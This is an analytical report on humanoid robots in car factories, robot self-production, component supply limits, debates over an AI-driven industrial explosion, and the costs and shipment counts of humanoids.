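Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that now also builds electric cars, has published the best before-and-after numbers for a single job. A humanoid takes self-tapping nuts from an automatic feeder and places them in a fixture, where the station tightens them (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The nuts are hard to seat because they are ridged inside.

In March 2026 two Xiaomi robots ran for three hours without a person controlling them. They succeeded 90.2 percent of the time and met the line's cycle time of 76 seconds. One station can run about 142 cycles in three hours at that pace, so about 14 would have failed. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that Xiaomi called the trial an internship.

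By July, after about four months of repeated runs and software changes, the robots' success rate on the nut job had risen to 98 percent, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Xiaomi had also started the robots on two new jobs, sorting flexible side panels for the center console and folding empty parts bins. The robots succeeded at both 90 percent of the time, about the same as their initial rate on the nut job.

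One percentage point sounds like a small gap, but it means that the robot fails twice as often as a person. A robot that handles one part a minute and succeeds 98 percent of the time fails on average once in

$$\frac{1}{1-0.98} = 50 \text{ parts},$$

or about every 50 minutes. At 90.2 percent it would fail every 10 minutes.

The success rate determines how many people the robots need. Suppose someone takes five minutes to notice a failure, walk over, clear it and restart the robot. At a 90.2 percent success rate, each robot would take up about half of that person's time, so two robots would keep one attendant busy. At 98 percent, each robot would take up a tenth, and one attendant could in theory look after ten, though fewer in practice because two robots sometimes fail at once. The eight points that Xiaomi gained therefore matter far more than the first 50 would have, since a robot that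 succeeds half the time needs someone beside it all day.

Xiaomi gave no cycle time, running time or number of parts with the July figure, as Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out. A robot can often raise its success rate by moving more slowly, so the 98 percent is comparable with the March result only if the robot still finished within 76 seconds. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, has called production pace the hard gap between laboratory and factory, according to EqualOcean's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*.

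### Hyundai's plan for 25,000 robots

Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, so it can plan the robot and the factory together. At its plant near Savannah, Georgia, driverless carts have largely replaced forklifts, four-legged robots check the undersides of cars for flaws, and flat wheeled robots slide under finished cars and carry them to testing. In *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, Hansen (2026) toured the plant and found that vehicles go through many steps with no person in sight, but people still fill crucial roles.

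Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, is supposed to take over some of those roles in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Pilot operation of a training center at the Georgia plant |
| September 2026 | Training center opens fully |
| 2027 | Hyundai expands the center to about ten times its size |
| 2028 | Atlas starts sorting parts into line order at the Georgia plant |
| Second half of 2029 | Atlas starts work at Kia's plant in Georgia |
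| 2030 | Atlas starts assembling parts |
| "Next few years" | 25,000 Atlas robots at Hyundai and Kia plants worldwide |

At the training center, Atlas practices in a copy of a production area, and Hyundai checks the results and safety before any robot goes to a real line. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026) reports that Atlas is now learning to prepare materials and sort parts. The dates for the two Georgia plants come from *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* (The Asia Business Daily).

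Hyundai's plan to have robots sort parts before they assemble them makes sense, because assembly is harder for robots. In sorting, the robot picks up a loose part and drops it in a slot, and a worker who finds the wrong part in the trolley can swap it before it goes on the car. Assembly requires pushing one part into another and feeling whether it has seated. Robots from Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done much worse at that kind of fitting than at moving objects. Two years is not long to close the gap, so 2030 is the date in the plan that Hyundai seems most likely to miss.

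Hyundai has not set a year for its goal of 25,000 robots, and none of them works on a production line yet. The goal equals the number of robots in about a dozen body shops the size of Spartanburg's. 설 (2026), in *車공장이 휴머노이드 훈련장으로…완성차업계 '피지컬 AI' 경쟁*, warns against confusing it with the 30,000 robots a year that Hyundai wants a planned American factory to be able to make. Hyundai intends to be its own first customer so that Boston Dynamics has assured demand before it sells to others. That makes the plan more likely to happen, but it's weaker evidence that the robots pay than an order from an unrelated carmaker would be.

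Hyundai's workers in South Korea went on strike in July 2026, before the robots arrived, to demand a say in how the company uses them. Under Mohseni's model, this is the easiest time for the workers to bargain, because the plants can't run without them. A strike would cost Hyundai less in a plant where Atlas did most of the sorting and assembly.

Brent Stubbs, the Georgia plant's chief administrative officer, argues that robots will bring better jobs, and the plant has an apprenticeship in robot maintenance. Susan Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks that depends on the company. Employers can use robots to take over the dull work, or they can automate the interesting part and keep fewer, worse-paid people for the rest.

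### Why car plants come first

The car industry has more experience with robots than any other. Carmakers have engineers who can connect a new machine to the line, safety rules for working near one, and software that tracks every part. Gasgoo's *When Automotive Production Lines Meet Embodied AI* describes car plants as highly structured but still in need of flexibility, for example in final assembly and inspection. A robot there works with the same kinds of racks and bins every day, but their exact positions vary.

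Repetition also makes car plants good places to train robots. A job that comes round every 76 seconds gives a robot about 380 attempts in an eight-hour shift, whereas fixing a tap in one home would give it one attempt a year. Engineers can study each failure, change the software and have the robot try the same job again the next day. Xiaomi's four months at the nut station followed this pattern.

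Carmakers also say they have trouble keeping people in these jobs. Wan Xin, who heads strategy at UBTech's logistics venture, says the Chinese industry is short of people for assembly, picking and inspection, which involve a lot of bending and standing. He sells robots for those jobs, but BMW and Mercedes-Benz have chosen similar jobs for their tests.

The last reason is that some carmakers make their own humanoids. Hyundai, Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng can test unfinished robots in their own plants without persuading a customer. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo have to buy or borrow theirs, and all three are still running small trials. American plants have also had fewer suppliers to choose from since July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of humanoids from China.

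### Do these jobs need a human shape?

Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that simpler and cheaper machines can often sort parts, and called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem." General Motors is testing arms and hands without legs. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, who used to work at Tesla, considers hands very useful in a car plant but doubts that legs are. Renault introduced a robot with no head, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

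Figure's results at Spartanburg support the skeptics, because the robot spent six months repeating one job in one place, which is the kind of work fixed robots do best. It took about 1.2 million steps for 30,000 loads, or about 40 steps and 11 meters per load. Much of that walking was presumably back and forth between the same rack and the same fixture. AEON, which rolls at up to 2.4 meters a second, could cover 11 meters in about five seconds, and an arm standing between the rack and the fixture might not need to travel at all.

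Robot makers reply that fixed machines are cheap only if the job stays the same. Suppose a carmaker spends $300,000 to design and install a fixed loader. That adds $1 to the cost of each car if the loader handles 300,000 cars, but $10 if a model change forces the carmaker to scrap it after 30,000. Cang Yu, a vice president at Galbot, says that battery packs of the same specification can differ even in where the label goes, and that a plant may not earn back the cost of a new line before the next change. A robot that needs only new software could move to the next model at once.

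That argument favors flexible robots, but a flexible robot doesn't need legs. Factory floors are flat, and BMW and Volvo chose a wheeled robot for their European tests. In a survey for *Humanoid robots*, a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, only about 40 percent of respondents considered legs and human-like hands necessary. The uses they named most often were moving materials (84 percent) and loading machines (79 percent), while only 35 percent named assembly.

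The best case for legs comes from jobs that need legs and hands together. Figure says a fixed arm can't do the sorting job at Spartanburg because the robot has to lean, step and reach at the same time, then pull a heavy cart down the line. That fairly describes why the job is awkward for a fixed arm, but BMW could use a wheeled robot to pick the parts and one of its existing automated vehicles to pull the cart. Figure hasn't compared its robot with that arrangement.

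Another argument for humanoids is that they already cost about as much as human workers. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports this for Digit, an Agility humanoid that carries bins at a car-parts factory owned by the German company Schaeffler. But this doesn't address Armstrong's argument, because he compares humanoids with conveyors and carts, which are often cheaper than either humanoids or people.

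Geordie Rose, then head of Sanctuary AI, called two-legged robots "essentially useless" with the motors then available, according to IBM's *The rise of robotics in the auto industry*. His company sold a wheeled robot, so he had a commercial interest in the claim, and walking robots have improved since. Cheaper wheeled robots could well prevail in car plants, where the floors are flat, but that wouldn't settle much about AI's dependence on people, because some of the repair work behind AI takes place where wheels can't go. If carmakers turn out not to need legs, robot makers will lose the customers who were going to pay for improving legged robots.

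### Five questions for the car plants

Humanoids in car plants load, sort or carry parts. Hyundai expects humanoids to do assembly work from 2030. None of these projects has a humanoid that repairs other machines. Lee Min-hyung reports that Boston Dynamics is talking to chip companies about Atlas. So far, though, the humanoid work closest to AI hardware is handling batteries at CATL and Leipzig.

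No carmaker has published how often people have to intervene in its robots' work. Figure's target was zero interventions per shift. Xiaomi's July result implies about one failure an hour at its own cycle time. At that rate, one person could look after several robots, but the line could not run unattended. People also still record the training demonstrations, lay out the stations and decide which jobs the robots do.

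Very few humanoid robots work in car plants. BMW has two in Leipzig, and Xiaomi used two in March. The largest group with a published count is the nearly 100 wheeled AgiBots at Fulin. Hyundai plans to use 25,000. Tesla uses an unknown number of Optimus robots in its own plants.

Startups and carmakers build the robots, and people do most of the work and all of the repairs. Stubbs's apprentices in Georgia are learning to maintain the robots, and Hyundai expects to need technicians for the foreseeable future.

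Google is the only frontier AI developer whose models have run a humanoid on a carmaker's working production line, at Mercedes-Benz. Figure and Xiaomi use their own models. If Hyundai meets its goal of 25,000 humanoids, Google DeepMind's agreement with Boston Dynamics could also put Google's software into them, without Google building or paying for the robots.

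## Robots that build robots

People still build the humanoids that carmakers are testing, and people make most of the parts. Several robot makers want humanoids to take over some of this work. If machines could do all the work, from mining the metal to testing the finished robot, the number of robots could grow without more factory workers.

Companies use the phrase "robots building robots" for two things. One is ordinary automation with fixed machines, which car factories have used for decades. The other is humanoid labor, in which humanoid robots work on the line that makes them. Only humanoid labor lets a factory add to its workforce with its own output.

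Apart from Tesla's Optimus lines, these are some of the main factories and plans.

| Factory | Reported so far | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's BotQ, US | Over 350 Figure 03 robots built | 12,000 a year, with humanoids working on the line |
| XPeng, Guangzhou, China | First IRON robot off the line, September 2026 | Mass production by the end of 2026 |
| UBTech, Liuzhou, China | In production since September 2026 | 10,000 a year |
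| Leju Robotics, Foshan, China | Workshop operating by August 2026 | Over 10,000 a year |
| Apptronik and Jabil, US | Pilot announced in February 2025 | Apollo robots helping to build Apollo |
| Hyundai, US | Site not final in August 2026 | 30,000 a year |

### Figure's BotQ

Figure builds its robots at its own factory, BotQ. In 2025 it planned to have humanoids helping there within the year, according to Figure's *BotQ*. They would assemble key components and carry goods between stations, so Figure wouldn't need to install conveyors. Figure said in a 2026 progress update that its finished robots go to research, data collection, housework and commercial projects. It didn't mention any working on the line, so the plan has probably slipped.

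Figure describes ordinary automation. One machine greases the gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun, and a robot picks up, scans and tests battery cells. Redesigning the humanoid probably saved more labor than either. Some parts used to take over a week on a cutting machine, and Figure can now make them in under 20 seconds with steel molds.

BotQ's line has more than 150 workstations and 50 inspection points. Each robot goes through over 80 tests, then does squats, shoulder presses and jogging to expose early faults. Just over 80 percent of robots pass on the first attempt, and the rest need to be diagnosed and fixed. Figure raised its pace from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. If the line ran nonstop at that rate, it would make 8,760 robots a year, fewer than the 12,000 Figure announced.

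### Factories in China

XPeng's line has the highest published automation figure. XPENG (2026) says machines carry out more than 80 percent of the core processes. Business Today's *A factory run by robots?* (2026) described this as robots assembling robots. However, according to TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026), XPeng's own team designed the line by adapting carmaking methods. This suggests ordinary automation rather than IRON robots building one another.

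The 80 percent is also a share of processes, not of working time. Suppose building a robot takes 100 processes. Machines do 80 of them, which would take a person three minutes each, and people do the other 20, awkward fitting jobs that take 15 minutes each. The machines save 240 minutes of work, but people still do 300, more than half the total. XPeng's first robot walked off the line by itself, but Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* points out that one finished robot doesn't show that the line can produce robots in volume.

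UBTech's Liuzhou plant opened four days after XPeng's announcement. It can produce a robot every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, so the plant could make far more by running at night if it had the parts and the buyers. Both Gasgoo and Le Quotidien du Peuple en ligne's *« Des robots qui construisent des robots »* (2026) used the slogan of robots building robots. UBTech makes humanoids for factory work, and some may well help at Liuzhou, but the slogan would be just as accurate if fixed robot arms did all the work.

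Leju's Foshan factory has 24 assembly processes and is meant to finish a robot every 30 minutes, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Leju's pilot line in Shenzhen took two hours per robot. A photograph in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) shows staff testing robots in the Foshan workshop.

PrimeBOT has increased its output the fastest. Its line went from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days, and the company made its 10,000th humanoid two weeks after its 5,000th, according to Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). Making 5,000 robots in two weeks takes about 357 a day, more than the line's 240, so PrimeBOT must have a second line or other sources of supply. Xinhua calls the machines personal robots, which suggests that few of them will work in factories.

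### Apptronik and Hyundai

Apptronik has the most explicit plan for humanoid robots to help build more of themselves. In February 2025, Apptronik and Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, agreed that Jabil would make Apollo robots and use them in its factories, including on the lines that build Apollo (Apptronik and Jabil, 2025). New robots would do inspection, sorting, delivery to the line, fixture loading and some sub-assembly before going to customers, according to Circuits Assembly's *Apptronik and Jabil Collaborate to Scale Production of Apollo Humanoid Robots*. This work would also serve as a final test, and robots would leave once they had passed, so Jabil would have to keep some for Apollo to build Apollo on a large scale. Google, a frontier AI developer, owns part of Apptronik.

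Hyundai wants to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year at an American factory by 2028, according to Humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Motor Group plans deployment of 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots*. In August 2026 José Muñoz, Hyundai Motor's chief executive, said that customers had guaranteed the first 25,000 orders, but the company was still looking for a site, Manufacturing Dive reports. Hyundai plans to put 25,000 robots in its own plants, so the guaranteed customers are probably Hyundai and Kia. Hyundai doesn't plan for Atlas to start assembling car parts until 2030, and the robot would presumably have to manage that before it could assemble another Atlas.

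### What people still do and where the parts come from

The steps left to people are mostly ones that robots do badly. Wiring is one, because cables are as awkward to handle as cloth and rope. Workers also have to fit the many small parts of the hands and wrists by feel, and work out why a finished robot failed its test. The cause could be a bad part, a loose connector or a software fault. People also repair the robots after delivery. Figure is expanding its service operation for robots at its headquarters, at customers' sites and in homes. Atlas can change its own battery, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), but replacing a worn wrist is much harder.

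Final assembly is only the last stage of making a robot. Figure assembles its own actuators, hands and batteries but buys many of the parts, and it has had to approve hundreds of suppliers. Its robot contains more than three dozen specialized kinds of component, some of which need their own manufacturing processes, such as winding motors or making flexible screens.

Gears are the tightest constraint, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the precise sets of gears between its motors and its joints. The world makes about 3 million of one type, the planetary reducer, each year, and the design that Denain and Rivière studied uses six. Existing output would therefore support

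$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year},$$

about 30 times the 16,000 that they estimate the world made in 2025, and only if no other industry got any. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

Japanese companies long led this trade, but Chinese makers are taking it over by investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Chinese suppliers, robot makers and customers are often in the same industrial areas, so they can improve parts quickly. A new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

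Most of these motors also need strong magnets containing neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China makes most of the world's supply, and since April 2025 it has required export licenses for some of the other rare earths that help the magnets withstand heat. The robots' most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan. Hyundai is trying to secure its own supply of parts. Its affiliate Hyundai Mobis will supply Atlas's actuators, according to Boston Dynamics. *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026) reports that the group is also signing up other Korean suppliers and aims to have key parts ready for mass production in 2027. Using these suppliers would shift some of the dependence from Chinese workers to Korean ones.

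### How many robots could one robot build?

The answer depends on how much of this work counts. For illustration, suppose a humanoid works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, which is worth 2,500 hours of human labor. If building a robot takes only 20 hours of final assembly, it could build

$$\frac{2{,}500}{20} = 125 \text{ robots a year}.$$

Now suppose that the mining, smelting, gear cutting, chipmaking and everything else in the supply chain bring the total to 1,000 hours. The same robot could build

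$$\frac{2{,}500}{1{,}000} = 2.5 \text{ robots a year}.$$

If every new robot started building others as soon as it was finished and nothing ran short, the fleet would double every $\ln 2 / r$ years, where $r$ is the number of robots each one builds in a year. That comes to two days for 125 and a little over three months for 2.5. In practice the fleet could not double in two days, because robots that could only do final assembly would run out of gears almost immediately.

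Even for final assembly, 20 hours is optimistic today. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid factory, RoboFab, and wants to make 10,000 robots a year there. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours per robot. If BotQ had one person at each of its 150 workstations and turned out a robot an hour, it would need 150 hours per robot. Denain and Rivière think that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. So 20 hours is plausible only for an industry hundreds of times larger than today's.

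The 1,000 hours is also a guess, but a robot's price gives a rough check. If a robot costs $30,000 and all of that ends up as wages at $30 an hour, the robot takes 1,000 hours of work to make. Some of the money goes to profits and equipment, which lowers the number, while lower wages in Asian factories raise it.

Durability matters as much as speed. In the second example, a robot has to run for almost five months to do as much work as went into building it. If it wore out after a month, an outcome Musk wants to rule out for Optimus, it would have done about 208 hours of work, and the fleet would shrink even if every robot did nothing but build others.

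### The case for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect robots to build more robots quickly once AI is good enough to run them. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robot factories run without people, and the number of robots doubles on the order of once a year with today's physical technology. In the third, tiny machines build things, and doubling might take days or weeks.

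Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up along the way, because making more of a product usually makes it cheaper. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. As an illustration, take three doublings at a year each, the next three at six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6 \text{ years},$$

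however many doublings follow. No physical process can do that, so the pattern has to break somewhere. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the limit: fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats in about six weeks.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, bases his estimate on existing car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. If car plants could convert half of that capacity to robots weighing 80 kilograms, they could make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. Reaching that rate by starting from 10,000 robots a year and doubling output annually would take 17 years. Todd thinks robots would add little at first, because plenty of people are available to work in factories, but would matter more once people became hard to hire.

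The most detailed calculation is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and can therefore control robots. He argues that robot hardware is already good enough, because people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s. His calculation uses government tables of what about 400 American industries buy from one another, such as the ore and electricity used to make aluminum. He replaces every worker with a robot or a share of a data center, then calculates how fast the industries together could grow if they reinvested everything they made.

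As a simplified example, suppose $100 worth of factories, mines and machines can make $60 worth of new ones a year, after replacing whatever wore out. If the new ones start work immediately, the total doubles in about 14 months. In Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1*, the growth rate is 56 percent a year with equipment running as much as it does now, which means doubling in about 15 months, and 79 percent with much heavier use, which means doubling in about 11. Doubling takes longer than the three months in the labor example because the robots also have to reproduce the factories, mines and power plants they use.

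Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start growing that way immediately, so Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition. In the model, energy output takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second time. With equipment running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

### Objections and replies

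Much of the criticism concerns suppliers. One reader told Todd that factories usually stop for lack of parts, not lack of floor space, and that a humanoid's precise joints have more in common with surgical robots than with cars. The reader expected scaling up to take 20 years. The Korean reporter 설 similarly argues that an electric car's motor and battery pack don't fit a humanoid, so carmakers' main advantage is their experience in mass production. Todd has replied that converting only half the car plants would still produce half a billion robots a year, but this doesn't solve the shortage of gears.

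Denain and Rivière's estimate is far lower than Todd's. They think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand soared at the end of 2027. Their estimate leaves out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. They don't treat the gear shortage as permanent. Making reducers requires accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimeter but no clean rooms, and output could rise 10 to 30 times if demand were strong enough.

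Machine tools, which cut and shape the metal for other machines, raise a similar problem. Binder agrees that they are in short supply, but in his model machinery output doubles within months because the industry is small and the rest of the economy can put more resources into it. That result depends on the assumption that a planner always invests in the right industry. Real investors would start later and make mistakes, and Binder accepts that this would add time.

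Chips may be harder to scale. A commenter on Part 1 argued that advanced chip plants are so complex and slow to build that extra money might not speed them up much. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail. His figures assume that a server costing about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, can replace more than a hundred workers. Today's models are far from that, since GPT-6 Astra could cost hundreds of dollars an hour when it controls a robot directly.

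Raw materials look like a weaker objection. Binder finds that poorer ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1 percent of output. Oil is the exception, because the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Solar panels also take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, according to one commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's article, so a factory running only on solar power couldn't copy itself much faster than that. This limit would delay the later, faster stages more than the first one.

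Repairs got less attention in the original estimates. In the discussion of Todd's article, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an engineer described flights to Monterrey, Mexico, full of technicians going to service factory equipment. The engineer also calculated that a car running 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and need roughly 22 times the usual maintenance. Todd conceded that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. In the illustration above, 1,000 hours of repairs over a robot's life would take as much labor as building it.

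The last dispute matters most for AI's dependence on people, because it concerns tasks that machines may never do. If 5 percent of the work still needs people, output can grow only 20-fold before workers run out. Binder accepts the arithmetic but thinks that people displaced from other jobs could do the remaining tasks until machines learned them. That works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but it's less convincing for chipmaking because of the unwritten know-how that Lee described. The people who do those tasks would keep their leverage until machines could do them.

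Binder's results also depend on full automation, and he gives no probability for it. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. The calculations make a strong case that growth would be fast if robots could do every job, but robots can't do that yet and still struggle to screw in a light bulb.

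### The closest factory

Figure's BotQ factory comes closest to self-reproduction. Figure designs the robot and the model that controls it, assembles the actuators, hands and batteries at BotQ, and has said that its humanoids will work there. XPeng reports more automation, but it apparently comes from fixed equipment that XPeng's robots don't make. Apptronik's plan is similar to Figure's, but Jabil would run the factory.

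To reproduce itself, BotQ would need humanoids that could do its assembly work, including wiring, testing and repairs. It would also need its own sources of gears, magnets, chips and motor windings, the machines that make its molds, and a power supply. If Figure's robots took over all 150 workstations, they would replace about 150 of the 1,000 hours in the illustration, and people elsewhere would still do the other 850.

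## What humanoid robots cost and how many analysts expect

Figure's BotQ factory and its rivals can keep growing only if customers buy the robots, and most companies will buy them only if using them costs less than hiring people for the same work. Makers advertise a robot's price, but its speed and the supervision it needs affect the cost of the work more.

### List prices, rents and estimates

Published figures for humanoid robots range from under $4,000 to more than $130,000, partly because some are makers' list prices and others are bills of materials. A bill of materials is the total cost of a robot's parts, without assembly, development or profit. Makers rarely publish it, so analysts estimate it.

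Unitree sells some of the cheapest humanoids. Its small walking robot, the R1, starts at about $4,900, according to The Construct's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Buying Guide (2026)*, but the American reseller RoboStore charges nearly twice as much, according to its page *The Unitree R1 Was Named a Best Invention of 2025*. Unitree aims the R1 at universities, hobbyists and early adopters, according to Humanoid.guide. Full-size machines cost far more. Unitree has also released an even cheaper model, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930* (2026).

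1X rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month, or about $18,000 over three years, Fortune (2026) reports. Western companies spend $90,000 to $100,000 to build each robot at the pilot stage, according to Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026). Unless 1X builds its robot for far less than that, it will lose money on many of its rentals.

Figure and Boston Dynamics don't appear to have published prices for Figure 03 and Atlas, so the pilot-stage range is the closest guide. Counterpoint Research estimates the manufacturing cost of the third version of Tesla's Optimus. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives the cost of an earlier version's parts, from an analysis cited by the consultancy McKinsey. That earlier version would cost nearly three times as much without Chinese suppliers.

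| Robot | Amount | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree two-armed robot | From $3,930 | List price | CnTechPost |
| Unitree R1 | From about $4,900 | List price | The Construct |
| Unitree R1 in the US | From $8,990 | Reseller's price | RoboStore |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | List price | Fortune |
| Unitree G1 in the US | From $17,990 | Reseller's price | RoboStore |
| Unitree H1 | About $90,000 | List price in 2025 | Humanoid.guide |
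| 1X household robot | $499 a month | Rent | Fortune |
| Optimus, second version | $46,000, or $131,000 without Chinese parts | Estimated parts cost | RoboHorizon |
| Optimus, third version | Over $60,000 | Estimated manufacturing cost, late 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Figure 03, Atlas | $90,000 to $100,000 | Estimate for Western pilot robots in general | Bank of America Institute |

The average humanoid robot sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Unitree is cutting its prices but still keeps a gross margin of about 60 percent on an average price of about $25,000, according to Morgan Stanley figures in CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says*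 (2026). That implies each robot costs Unitree about $10,000 to make.

### What the parts cost

Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese-built humanoid to cost just under $17,000 in 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. It also forecasts each component's share of that total.

| Component | Share of parts cost, 2030 | Share of $17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators that extend and contract | 27% | $4,590 |
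| Actuators that rotate | 24% | $4,080 |
| Hands | 19% | $3,230 |
| Computer and control system | 10% | $1,700 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 4% | $680 |
| Battery and power | 4% | $680 |
| Everything else | 12% | $2,040 |

Actuators and hands make up 70 percent of the total. The computer and the battery are cheaper because makers of phones and electric cars already buy similar parts in huge quantities. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives similar proportions for today's robots, with 40 to 60 percent for actuators, 10 to 20 for sensors, 10 to 15 for computing, and 5 to 10 each for the structure and the battery. McKinsey counts most of the hand's parts under actuators and sensors, so the two breakdowns don't match line by line.

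McKinsey estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid robot now cost $30,000 to $150,000, and puts the industry's long-term target at under $20,000. Reaching that target requires high-volume production, but suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while orders are small, and orders stay small while robots are expensive.

*Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consultancy Roland Berger, found that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use. Counterpoint estimates that hands make up nearly 20 percent of the parts cost of the third Optimus, so a new pair could cost up to $12,000. Replacing them every year for five years could cost almost as much as all the robot's original parts.

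### The cost of an hour

Suppose a company pays $50,000 for a robot, runs it for 5,000 hours a year for three years, and spends $7,500 a year on upkeep. An hour of the robot's time costs

$$\frac{50{,}000/3 + 7{,}500}{5{,}000} \approx 4.83 \text{ dollars}.$$

That looks cheap beside a worker who costs $40 an hour. But somebody has to watch the robot, and most humanoids are slower than people. If one $40-an-hour supervisor looks after ten robots, each robot-hour costs another $4. If the robot works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so a human-equivalent hour costs

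$$\frac{4.83 + 40/10}{0.5} \approx 17.70 \text{ dollars}.$$

With one supervisor for every two robots, the cost rises to

$$\frac{4.83 + 40/2}{0.5} \approx 49.70 \text{ dollars},$$

which is more than the worker costs. The table gives the cost of a human-equivalent hour at other speeds.

| Supervision | One-fifth of human speed | Half speed | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24 | $10 | $5 |
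| One person per ten robots | $44 | $18 | $9 |
| One person per two robots | $124 | $50 | $25 |

Cutting a robot's price would lower the cost of its work less than reducing supervision or increasing its speed. With one supervisor for every two robots at half speed, the work costs about $50 an hour. Halving the robot's price to $25,000 would cut that to $46, and the work would still cost $43 an hour if the robot were free. Having each supervisor oversee ten robots instead would save $32 an hour, and doubling the speed would save $25.

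Xiaomi's nut-loading robots have already improved by roughly this much, since their higher success rate would in theory let one attendant look after ten robots instead of two. XPeng estimated in 2025 that its humanoid was 20 percent as efficient as a person. That corresponds to the left-hand column, where the robot costs more than the worker even with one supervisor per ten robots.

The calculation favors the robot in two ways. First, it assumes 5,000 hours of work a year, or 20 hours a day for 250 days, whereas Figure 02 ran for about 1,250 hours in ten months at BMW. At that rate, about 1,500 hours a year, the $17.70 would rise to about $40. Second, it leaves out the cost of new hands, which at $12,000 a year would raise the $17.70 to about $22.50.

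Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for robots priced at $20,000 to $30,000. Spread over the 15,000 hours in the example, the purchase price of a $25,000 robot comes to $1.67 an hour, which leaves 33 cents for electricity and repairs and nothing for supervision. A longer working life would lower the purchase cost per hour. But a supervisor paid $40 an hour would add $2 an hour per robot even if they oversaw 20 robots.

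### How many humanoids companies shipped

Nobody has an exact count of the humanoids that companies have shipped, and the research firms that track the market disagree.

| Source of the count | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | | Over 30,000 |

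The 2025 figures come from Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and CGTN (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three of the 2026 counts. The firms differ even on single companies, with figures for the largest maker, AgiBot, ranging from 8,400 to 9,700 for the first half of 2026.

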